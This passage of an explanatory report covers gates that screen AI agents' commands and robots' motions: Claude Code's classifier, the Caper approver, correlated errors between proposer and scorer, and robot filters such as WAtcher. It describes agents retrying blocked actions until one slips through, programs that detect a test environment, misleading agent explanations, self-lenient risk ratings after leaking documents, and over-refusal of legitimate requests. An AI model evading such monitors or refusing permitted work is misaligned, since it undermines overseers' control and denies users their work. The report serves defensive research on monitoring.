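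Predicting a command's effects would take fewer resources than running it. The researchers had a model read the command and any files it referred to, up to three levels deep, and describe what would happen. They also varied how much of the session the approver received.

| Information given to the approver | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Session record | 17.6% | 61.8% |
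| Session record and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Session record and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Prediction prevented harm about as well as observation, since the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, but it did not reduce false blocks. For instance, the model could not read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every safe twin that used one. Observation let the approver both stop harmful commands and clear harmless ones.

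The approver can do without the user's request, as in the last row of the table, only in tasks like these, where no user would want the hidden damage. In ordinary work, deleting a folder can be what one user asked for and a serious loss for another, and the approver can't tell which from a report of the effects alone. Even with better evidence, the approver still needs good judgment. With a weaker model as the approver, observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

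Caper adds little delay to a model-based check. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as it took without the report. Taking snapshots and recording effects added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. Caper keeps the result of an approved command, so the command runs only once.

Caper's main limitation is that it can reverse only local effects. Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or bring back a deleted cloud database. With the network turned off, Caper would record that a command tried to reach a server, but not what it would have done there. This leaves out some of the most serious cases, including the deletion of branches on a shared server described in the first section. Wu and colleagues suggest sending network traffic to a stand-in that returns placeholder answers, which would show the attempted request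 but not its real consequences.

Caper also checks only shell commands, and only one run of each. A program could run harmlessly during the check and do damage later, and an attacker could write one that detects the test environment. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

Incomplete or outdated information can mislead a scorer too. When Beno cut actions off after 16 kilobytes, 19 of 21 models missed more hazards, by 9 to 39 percentage points, though only 20 actions were long enough to be cut. *StateWise* (2026) studies agents that rely on outdated notes about a system. In 150 cases with incorrect notes, checking the notes against current evidence before acting raised the share of correct decisions from 38.7% to 93.3%.

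### What the proposer says about it

An agent often explains its reason for an action before taking it, and that explanation may include useful facts. Claude Code's classifier receives neither the explanation, which could be persuasive but false, nor the results of earlier commands, which could contain hostile instructions. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the results. If an instruction in a file leads the agent to try to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the transfer without seeing the file.

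After comparing several sets of inputs, Anthropic chose to give its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions. Adding the agent's messages and the results of commands worsened performance on its test set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the verdict. Giving the classifier only the agent's actions produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic published no figures for these comparisons and did not report the effects of the agent's messages and the command results separately.

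Other research supports the concern about unverified claims. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu gave models a risky action with a note saying that someone had authorized it. Several models approved such actions far more often when the note omitted the warning that this claim was unverified. Ordinary summaries of an agent's work often dropped this warning, even without an attacker. Telling models to reject unverified claims did not reliably solve the problem, because some still accepted them and others began to refuse legitimate requests.

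Wang and colleagues directly tested the effect of an agent's explanation. One model planned and proposed commands, and a smaller model reviewed them. The first version of the reviewer received the user's messages, a record of earlier commands, and the proposed command. The second version also received the planner's stated goal and a quotation from the user, which software had checked against the user's words.

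| 96 tasks each | Unauthorized change | Completed safely | Left incomplete |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original requests, no explanation | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| Original requests, with explanation | 2 | 7 | 87 |
| Environment name clarified, no explanation | 25 | 32 | 39 |
| Environment name clarified, with explanation | 18 | 19 | 59 |

On the original requests, the explanation appeared to prevent most unauthorized changes, but the agent also did less. On the clarified requests, the reduction from 25 to 18 could easily be due to chance, but safe completions clearly fell. Among runs that changed anything, 49% of those with the explanation included an unauthorized change, compared with 43% of those without it. The explanation seems to have made the reviewer stricter without making it better at telling good actions from bad ones.

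This is the opposite of the effect Anthropic feared, but the two findings are compatible. The planner was not trying to deceive anyone, and the reviewer had instructions to reject commands that did not match the stated goal. The experiment also introduced the explanation and the quotation check together. It provides no evidence about an agent that argues skillfully for a harmful action.

A more precise explanation did not solve the problem either. In a third version, the planner had to name the objects it wanted to change, and the smaller model wrote the commands itself. The planner accurately named every object that later changed, but 29 of the 96 clarified tasks still included an unauthorized change because it had picked the wrong objects. The smaller model couldn't look at the environment, so it couldn't detect the error. Telling it to decline when unsure left the result almost unchanged,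 at 30 tasks. The arrangement helped when the planner added unrequested work, because the smaller model could carry out only the authorized part. It completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 of 30 for a reviewer that had to accept or reject the whole command.

Yang and colleagues measured how much worse models judge actions when they can't see the results of commands. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's identifier, while the job's owner appears in the result of an earlier query. Even with the scope stated, models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without those results and 4% with them. Five of Qwen Code's seven remaining misses and one of Claude Code's two were cancellations of this kind. None of the results in this test contained hostile instructions aimed at the checker, so the test did not measure the danger of showing them.

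Developers may be able to keep most of the benefit by giving the scorer facts that trusted software has collected, such as the owner of a job, instead of everything the agent has read. Claude Code does this for the servers an agent may send code to. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier trusts the addresses configured when the session began, but not ones added or changed during the session. An agent therefore can't make a server trusted by adding it to the project's configuration.

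*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on agents that make their own authorization decisions. It used 135 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed only in who had written a document or what the user was permitted to do. Without that information, ten models handled both tasks in a pair correctly only 5.8% of the time. When software labeled the source of each document and listed the user's permissions, the figure rose to 49%. The models then refused most unauthorized requests but still failed to carry out 37% of the authorized ones, often because they treated the material as too sensitive.

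## What happens when the proposer and the scorer make the same mistakes?

A scorer prevents little harm if it accepts the same bad actions that its proposer tends to suggest. In that case, its miss rate on other agents' mistakes understates how often it misses the proposer's. Language models share many errors, and they rate an action more leniently when they have just produced it. Choosing a scorer from another company helps less than one might expect, and it is often more useful to give the scorer different information from the proposer.

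### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a share u of a proposer's actions is unsafe. The gate lets through a share f of the unsafe actions (its miss rate) and stops a share r of the safe ones (its false-block rate). Of all proposals, uf are unsafe and pass, while (1 − u)(1 − r) are safe and pass. The unsafe share of accepted actions is therefore

uf / [uf + (1 − u)(1 − r)].

The table applies this to a gate with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5%.

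| Unsafe share of proposals | Unsafe share of accepted actions |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 30% |

In every row, the gate divides the ratio of unsafe to safe actions by 9.5. How much danger remains depends on the proposer.

The same formula works for faulty code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches at three effort settings. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Across all 810 reviews, the models accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 16.7% of incoming patches were wrong, 11% of accepted patches would be wrong. If half of incoming patches were wrong, 39% of accepted patches would be. The 59% rate may be too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original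 request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

When the gate blocks an action, the agent can keep proposing others until one passes. This doesn't lower the share of accepted actions that are unsafe. For the proposer in the last row of the table, the first try has an 8% chance of running an unsafe action, a 19% chance of running a safe one, and a 73% chance of being blocked. If the agent keeps trying until an action passes, the chance that that action is unsafe is 30%. Retrying gets more work done, but makes an unsafe action almost four times as likely.

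Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a good result after at most N independent tries as

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ],

where s is the chance that the gate accepts a proposal and a is the chance that a proposal is both good and accepted. More tries bring the result closer to a/s but never above it. A gate without retries has a cost too. When a coding agent had one attempt at each software problem, a gate reduced the share it solved from 32.5% to 25.1% by rejecting correct patches.

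*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows this limit on short programming tasks. Models wrote programs until one passed a basic set of tests, and the researchers then ran a more thorough set. Programs that passed the basic tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. Tasks that need many attempts also tend to be harder, so a program that passes after many attempts is more likely to be wrong. Once the researchers assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation, and for some weak models it was zero.

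The miss rate can also change with the proposer. On one of the same task sets, Iyengar found that the basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A better proposer makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to catch. Of 19 scorers with adjustable thresholds, 16 accepted more wrong mathematics answers from a large Llama model than from a small one. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each model. An operator who upgrades the proposer should therefore remeasure the gate's error rates.

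### Several attempts at a dangerous action

If an agent makes three dangerous attempts against a gate with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported, and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that it blocks all three is 0.83³, or 57%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore 43%. That chance rises to 61% with five attempts and 84% with ten.

This is a reason to stop an agent after several blocks. Claude Code's auto mode asks the user after three blocks in a row, and Anthropic says it shuts the agent down instead if there is no user interface. Stopping after the first block would keep the risk at 17%, but it would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, because most blocks are mistakes when dangerous actions are rare.

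Repeated blocks are also stronger evidence of danger than a single block. Suppose an agent's successive attempts are either all dangerous or all acceptable, and the errors are independent. With Anthropic's error rates, a dangerous action is about 200 times as likely to be blocked as an acceptable one. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance of danger is about 17% after one block and 98% after two.

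The errors are probably not independent. A misunderstanding that causes one false block can cause the next, which weakens the evidence from a series of refusals. A gate that always gave the same verdict on the same action would miss 17% of dangerous actions, however often the agent resubmitted them. Claude Code's checker gave different verdicts when researchers sent it identical actions several times, so if an agent tries the same dangerous action three times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is probably between 17% and 43%.

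### Why the top score is often too high

A scorer that ranks many candidates also tends to select one whose risk it has underestimated, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose ten commands all have a true risk of 5%, and the scorer's estimates follow a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the ten will be about 1.9% on average. With a hundred commands, the lowest will be close to zero.

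Selection can still help if the candidates differ in quality. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) splits the gain over a random choice into two parts:

gain = candidate opportunity − selection loss.

The first term is the best candidate's chance of success minus the average chance, and the second is the best candidate's chance minus the selected candidate's. If the average chance is 50%, the best candidate's is 80% and the selected candidate's is 65%, the gain is 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points. Adding candidates increases the first term, but it can increase the second by more. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, selecting harder on an imperfect score eventually reduces true quality, sometimes after improving it at first.

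*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how a scorer's errors can affect robot safety. A vision-language-action model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time in a simulated workspace, and a second simulation scored them by predicting each movement's progress and safety violations. The researchers gave the scorer one of three faults: errors of about 10 centimeters in object positions, an arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times under each condition.

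| | Safe completions | Runs with a violation |
|---|---:|---:|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, accurate scorer | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| 75 candidates, faulty scorers | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, even the faulty scorers improved the results a little, but they lost most of the safety benefit. In some groups of tasks, results got worse as the number of candidates grew. In the hardest human-robot interaction tasks, when the scorer's simulation made the arm respond too strongly, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. The researchers chose this group because it showed the effect clearly, so it is not typical.

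They also counted the unsafe movements that the scorer had predicted to be safe. For the position errors, they used a rule that discarded every movement with a predicted violation and chose the remaining movement with the most progress. Across the same decision points, this rule selected 95 unsafe movements when choosing from five candidates at each point and 161 when choosing from 75. Applying the scorer's predictions more strictly can't remove these movements, because the scorer predicted no violation for them.

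One partial remedy is to choose at random among the better candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. With 75 candidates and a faulty arm simulation, this raised safe completions from about 48% to 52–53% and reduced violations from 8–10% to 5–7%. The method helped less with position errors. It requires almost no extra computation, but the best amount of randomness depended on the type of fault, which an operator may not know.

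Choosing among several attempts can still help if the scorer can tell good attempts from plausible failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer on annotated failures and used it to choose among an agent's finished attempts. The chosen attempts succeeded on 90.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 78.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 81.8% and 75.6% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy on pairs of attempts is weaker evidence that a scorer can choose well from a larger set. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), models that judged research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound attempt out of five to eight than at picking it over a single faulty one.

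### Shared errors between models

Suppose 1,000 requests leave it unclear whether a folder is disposable. In 100 of them, the proposer wrongly decides that it is and proposes to delete it. The scorer would also get 100 of the 1,000 wrong. The number of wrong deletions depends on how many requests both get wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calculates this overlap from the two error rates and their correlation. It uses the formula given earlier for two correlated steps, with error rates in place of success rates.

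| Correlation | Wrong deletions | Miss rate on this proposer's mistakes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 37% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 100 | 100% |

The scorer's overall error rate is 10% in every row. An evaluator who tested it on mistakes unrelated to the proposer's would measure a 10% miss rate, even if the scorer would let through 37% of this proposer's wrong deletions. The filter formula should use the 37% figure.

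Correlations around 0.3 are realistic for language models, at least on factual questions. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false claims and found average correlations between 0.25 and 0.42, depending on the method and the pairing. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

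Similarity also affects how models judge each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes overlapped more with their own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. The more similar a checker's solutions were to those of the model it checked, the more wrong answers it accepted. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

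Lu and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is duplicated work. Models from two recent families used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% (Qwen3) and 73% (DeepSeek) of their solutions. A second check by the same model may add little if the model has already caught the errors it can catch.

These experiments mostly used questions with known answers. Agents' actions also depend on questions like who owns a file or what a user meant, and the experiments didn't measure how correlated the models' errors are on those. If the relevant fact is missing from both models' inputs, the correlation could be much higher than 0.3.

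### Leniency toward one's own actions

A model can also rate the same action differently depending on whether the action appears to be its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models on code reviews and simulated computer tasks. The models rated each patch or action both in the conversation where they had produced it and in a new conversation where the user presented it.

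The models generally rated work more favorably when they had just produced it themselves, especially if the work was bad. Their AUROC for judging whether patches were correct was 0.99 in a new conversation and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In one test with insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve a patch after writing it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Shifts toward harsher ratings were five to ten times less common.

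The bias came from the patch's position in the conversation, and was strongest when the model really had written the patch. Simply telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect. Letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

Developers can easily overlook this bias because they often test scorers on a fixed set of actions that other models or people produced. On such a set, the biased format can look as accurate as the unbiased one. In the patch test, a developer would have measured an AUROC of 0.99 on the fixed set but got 0.89 in use.

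The remedy is to put the action and its record into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes more computation, because the program can't reuse the work done for the agent's conversation. Claude Code and Codex already use separate reviewers, so they should largely avoid this bias. But a new conversation doesn't remove errors that the model would make in any context. Khullar and colleagues also ran only short, simple experiments and did not test long sessions with many steps.

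### Remedies and their costs

*A scorer from another model family.* Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the checker came from a different family than the model it checked. Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. In their main comparison, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the models' answers another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The results are compatible because the tasks differed. Lu and colleagues had models check worked solutions, which may resemble the checker's own, whereas Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same short claims.

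A scorer's error rate can matter as much as the correlation between its errors and the proposer's. Suppose the proposer and the scorer are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They are then both wrong 9.8% of the time. Switching to an equally accurate scorer from another model family, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. If the new scorer has the same correlation but is wrong 25% of the time, the figure is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost. Operators should therefore compare how often each candidate scorer misses the mistakes their own proposer makes, which requires labeled examples of those mistakes.

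*A panel of scorers.* Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% if the errors had been independent. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may reflect real ambiguity.

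Panels do better than a single scorer on some tasks. Iyengar compared one vote with the majority of nine votes drawn from eight models. On graduate-level science questions, using nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final success by 1 to 5 points. On mathematics problems it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models, and a majority vote repeats an error that most of the panel shares. In the earlier study of code patches, adding a second model's score also gave only a small improvement.

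Under a stricter rule, an action runs only if every gate approves it. If two gates each miss 10% of dangerous actions and block 5% of acceptable ones, with a correlation of 0.3 for both kinds of error, together they miss 3.7% of dangerous actions but block 8.3% of acceptable ones. The operator also pays for two checks per action. Panels of trained scorers cost more because someone has to train each scorer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that organizations typically train only one for each type of task.

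*Different information.* The previous section's argument about actions that look identical also has a more general form. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) shows that a scorer's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous cases it catches and the share of acceptable cases it allows, can't exceed

½ + ½ × TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between what the scorer sees in the two kinds of case. If that distance is 0.4, no scorer can exceed 70%, however capable it is. Adding more models that read the same record leaves this limit unchanged, whereas a new source of facts can raise it.

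*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this approach on payments, using twelve small models from four families, each reading one of three independent records. Misleading evidence in one record caused wrong approvals only among the models that read it. A rule that required approvals based on at least two records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule was equally safe but blocked 7.4%. The hard part is obtaining the records and keeping them separate. A company usually has an invoice and a supplier record to compare, but there may be no second record of what a user meant by "old files".

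*Scorers that are not language models.* Zanolini's two-record rule did not work in every test, because in one case the only models still approving a correct payment all read the same record. Adding a conventional program that compares the payment's fields with the records solved this in the cases tested. Such a program takes little compute and doesn't misread records the way a language model does. But people have to write its rules, and it can check only facts recorded in a comparable form. Scorers of this type can also make their own mistakes. The basic programming tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, and the faulty robot simulations approved more unsafe movements when they had more candidates to choose from.

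## Are robots safer with a risk scorer than with an end-to-end policy?

A robot's policy is the model that chooses its movements. Adding a risk scorer to an unchanged policy has cut hazardous runs by more than half in simulation and in a small test on a real arm. But some policies have achieved similar reductions without a scorer, by learning to avoid collisions during training. In two comparisons on the same tasks, the best safety-trained policies completed more tasks safely than policies with a filter added afterwards.

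### From one motion to several candidates

A vision-language-action model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of commands. In a typical setup, each command has seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then the model computes the next chunk from new camera images. Used alone, such a model is an end-to-end agent and provides no estimate of whether the robot will hit something while carrying out the chunk.

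Most of these models have some randomness in their output, so running one several times on the same images produces different chunks. A second model can predict the outcome of each chunk, and a scorer can rate the predictions. The robot then runs the best chunk, or stops if none is acceptable.

### WAtcher: a gate that reads predicted images

Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, started with a policy that already predicts video while it chooses its movements. WAtcher checks one candidate at a time:

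1. The policy proposes a chunk of 16 commands, which is about one second of motion.
2. The policy's video component generates a small image of the expected scene at the end of the chunk, one for each camera.
3. A separate small network, Safe-Guard, reads the current and predicted images, the state of the robot and the commands. It gives a risk score to each command and to the chunk as a whole, and the highest of these counts.
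4. If that score is below a threshold, the robot runs the chunk. Otherwise it backs up and tries again. In the simulated tests, three rejections in a row stop the robot.

To train Safe-Guard, the researchers altered recorded demonstrations, for example by aiming the gripper below the table surface or loosening its grip so that an object slips. They executed the altered motions, mostly in simulators, and labeled 25,434 examples by what physically happened. Of these, 7,392 ended in a hazard, such as an unintended contact or a dropped object. Harm labels are much easier to collect in a simulator because nothing real is damaged.

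The main test used 400 simulated trials on four tasks. The table separates hazardous trials by whether the first hazard was an unintended contact or an object losing its support.

| | Hazardous trials | Contact | Lost support | Task success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy alone | 108 (27.0%) | 52 | 56 | 78.5% |
| Geometric collision check | 60 (15.0%) | 11 | 49 | 79.3% |
| Safe-Guard without predicted images | 65 (16.3%) | 22 | 43 | 79.8% |
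| Safe-Guard | 39 (9.8%) | 14 | 25 | 81.8% |
| Safe-Guard and geometric check | 36 (9.0%) | 9 | 27 | 81.5% |

With a retrained Safe-Guard, 43 trials (10.8%) were still hazardous. The geometric check uses exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate. It prevented most contacts but few drops, because geometry doesn't show whether a grip will hold. Predicted images helped most with drops.

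Each check in the table rejected about 7% of the chunks. The similar rates matter because every rejection makes the robot back up, which can prevent a hazard even if the rejection was a mistake. In a smaller test of 160 trials, rejecting chunks at random reduced hazardous trials only from 24% to 22%, while Safe-Guard reduced them to 8% with the same share of rejections.

In the 400 trials, Safe-Guard missed 18% of the hazardous chunks and blocked 5.3% of the safe ones. Since fewer than 2% of all chunks were hazardous, nearly four out of five rejections were false alarms. The false alarms reduced task success only slightly because a retreat took 1.4 seconds on average and the robot could then continue. On four tasks outside Safe-Guard's training data, the share of hazardous trials fell less, from 29.8% to 17.3%.

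Shan and colleagues also tested Safe-Guard on a real arm in three staged situations: a bottle in the arm's path, a cup near the edge of the table, and an approach lowered by three centimeters. With Safe-Guard, hazards fell from 43 to 6 in 60 runs, and completed tasks rose from 18 to 44. A depth-camera collision check left 19 hazards. On five ordinary tasks, the arm succeeded in 151 of 200 trials without Safe-Guard and 148 with it. The staged runs show that Safe-Guard can recognize these dangers on real equipment, but not how often it would prevent an accident in normal use.

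General-purpose models scored risk much less accurately than Safe-Guard. On 300 test questions about whether a motion would cause a hazard, Safe-Guard had a balanced accuracy of 94.2%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-6-Astra and 73.0% for the best of ten general-purpose models. Richer inputs and an example of each type of hazard raised the best general-purpose result to 81.0%.

In WAtcher, the policy and Safe-Guard can make the same errors because they rely on the same video component. If that component cannot predict that a glass will tip over, the policy may propose the motion and Safe-Guard may accept it. However, using a separately trained video model to make Safe-Guard more independent of the policy also made it less accurate.

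### Learned ranking with fixed safety rules

Zhong and colleagues' proposer is meant to include a good action among its 16 candidates, which come from a vision-language-action model, a conventional motion planner and a library of skills. The predictor, which is meant to find that action, forecasts abstract features of the scene instead of images. The scorer then rewards progress and penalizes the predicted probabilities of collision, getting stuck and failure. It also penalizes uncertainty and rough movement.

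A fixed program, called a shield, makes the final check and rejects any candidate that would exceed the robot's joint or speed limits, cross a mapped obstacle or leave the robot unable to brake in time. If no candidate passes, the robot tries four responses in order: stop, back up, search again with more candidates, and ask a person.

The researchers ran 600 simulated episodes for each version of the system.

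| | Success | Collision | Stuck | Human intervention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% |
| Random candidate and shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 29% |
| Best candidate in hindsight | 74% | 1% | 4% | 6% |

The learned ranking halved collisions on its own. But the shield alone cut collisions by 14 points, compared with 15 for the full system, and the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. With the shield in place, the ranking mainly made the robot more useful, raising success by 7 points and nearly halving the share of episodes in which the robot got stuck. Choosing the best candidate in hindsight would have raised success by another 12 points, but the robot would still have failed in 26% of episodes. Only better proposals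 could fix those failures.

A very large penalty for collisions would not replace the shield. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the scorer assigns a risk of only 0.1% to a motion that is certain to cause a collision. The motion loses only 0.1 points, so it may still rank first. The shield does not have this weakness, but it covers only the hazards in its model of the robot and its surroundings. It could miss a transparent obstacle, or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

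This evidence is weaker than Shan and colleagues' because it comes only from simulation. The reported miss rates for predicted collisions are also hard to interpret. The researchers set every threshold to catch 90% of collisions on a validation set, which should leave about 10% missed. But on the test set, the full model missed 14% and a random scorer missed 88%.

### DILLO: screening without images

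*Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani et al., 2026) argues that a scorer doesn't need to predict images, because the policy already condenses camera images into internal numbers that should contain the distances and shapes that matter for the task. Its system, DILLO, gives these numbers and a candidate chunk of actions to a small language model, which writes a short prediction of the movement and a positive or negative verdict. The small model learned to do this from a larger model that was shown what happened in the simulator.

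The policy samples five candidates, and the robot runs one with a positive verdict. In three simulated tasks with 20 episodes each, the larger version of DILLO raised successes from 44 to 51 out of 60. It also raised success by 3 to 10 percentage points on four of five task sets in another simulator. On the fifth and most varied set, success fell from 71.4% to 70.5%. In a further analysis of 900 episodes from that set, moderate screening helped slightly, but strict screening reduced success by 4.4% because it rejected too many usable motions.

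The verdict is closer to a value score than a risk score. A chunk is negative if it stalls, moves erratically or leads toward task failure. A motion that completes the task but knocks over a vase could still be positive. Pappa and colleagues report task success, not collisions or damage, so these results don't show that DILLO makes a robot safer.

### When every candidate fails

If all five verdicts are negative, DILLO runs one of the rejected candidates anyway to keep the robot moving. This rule makes it a ranking scorer, like SayCan, rather than a gate, although Pappa and colleagues describe it as a safety filter.

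Suppose the policy's first choice would knock over a glass on 100 occasions. On 60 of them, at least one of the five candidates is harmless, and on the other 40, all five would knock the glass over. With a perfect scorer, DILLO would still knock over 40 glasses, while a robot that stopped when no candidate passed would knock over none. Even a perfect scorer therefore puts no upper limit on the harm the system can do.

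The size of the problem depends on how similar the candidates' errors are. If 30% of candidates are dangerous and their errors are independent, all five will be dangerous about 0.2% of the time. But if the policy locates the glass incorrectly, all five may share the error, and the figure could approach 30%.

DILLO's developers could easily change the rule to stop the robot, but the published success rates would no longer apply. Stopping is not always safe either. A robot can safely pause with its arm above an empty table, but not while tipping a pan of hot oil. Zhong and colleagues' shield therefore checks in advance that the robot will be able to brake. In WAtcher's main test, 2 of the 39 remaining hazards began during a retreat or a stop.

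### Delay

Safe-Guard adds 32 milliseconds to a decision that already takes 92. DILLO adds 260 to 380 milliseconds, depending on its size. An earlier system that predicts future scenes and has a vision-language model judge them takes 3.7 seconds. Zhong and colleagues' system takes 590 milliseconds to make a full decision on the robot's own computer and 165 with a nearby server. These times come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

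Delay is a safety issue when people are nearby. A hand moving at one meter per second travels 3 centimeters in 32 milliseconds and 59 centimeters in 590 milliseconds. To avoid this delay, Zhong and colleagues let the robot use the latest available ranking instead of waiting for a new one. The shield, which takes 14 milliseconds, still checks the motion.

### Does selecting for success also reduce harm?

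Earlier work on choosing among sampled actions aimed mainly to complete more tasks. V-GPS ranks a policy's candidate actions with a value function learned from recorded robot data, and *RoboMonkey* (2025) uses a verifier to choose among them. Zhong and colleagues cite two successors from 2026 that raised task success by about 6 to 18 percentage points. These gains don't show whether the robots caused less damage. The benchmark *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures the gap between task success and safety.

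Training results show that task success and safety can move in opposite directions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated household robots on three tasks and counted each time a robot broke a safety rule. One model, SPOC-DINOv2, was trained only by imitation, while another, FLaRe, was also trained with rewards for task success.

| Task | Success, SPOC-DINOv2 | Success, FLaRe | Violation cost, SPOC-DINOv2 | Violation cost, FLaRe |
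|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Find an object | 43% | 82% | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| Pick up an object | 86% | 91% | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Find and pick up an object | 14% | 61% | 14.0 | 43.4 |

FLaRe succeeded more often on all three tasks, but on the hardest one its violation cost was three times as high, possibly because a robot that gets further into a task has more chances to hit something. FLaRe learned from rewards rather than choosing among candidates, so this is indirect evidence about systems like V-GPS. But a selector that scores only success also ignores violations.

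### Training the policy to be safe

SafeVLA builds safety into the policy with constrained reinforcement learning. The aim is to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping the average violation cost below a limit. Training maximizes

expected reward − λ × expected cost,

and raises λ when the cost is above the limit. The network agent in the first section used a similar formula to choose each command, but here the trade-off shapes the policy before the robot is in use. No scorer runs afterwards, so there is no added delay.

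Zhang and colleagues filled simulated homes with hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects and knives near an edge, to produce enough violations to learn from. SafeVLA reduced the total violation cost over the three tasks by 84% compared with FLaRe, and raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points on average. On the hardest task, the violation cost fell from 43.4 to 8.1.

As with the conformal limits described earlier, a robot can stay within a limit on average cost and still cause rare disasters. The penalty can also make a robot too cautious, even where nothing is at risk.

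*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) addresses the second problem by using a scorer only during training. For each action, the scorer estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on if the robot does its best to stay safe. If the estimate is well above zero, the policy learns only from the task reward. Otherwise, it learns only to get back to safety. On a simulated navigation task, a policy trained this way reached 54% safe success. A policy trained with the same scorer as a penalty throughout reached 33%, with slightly more violations.

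### Filters and trained policies on the same tasks

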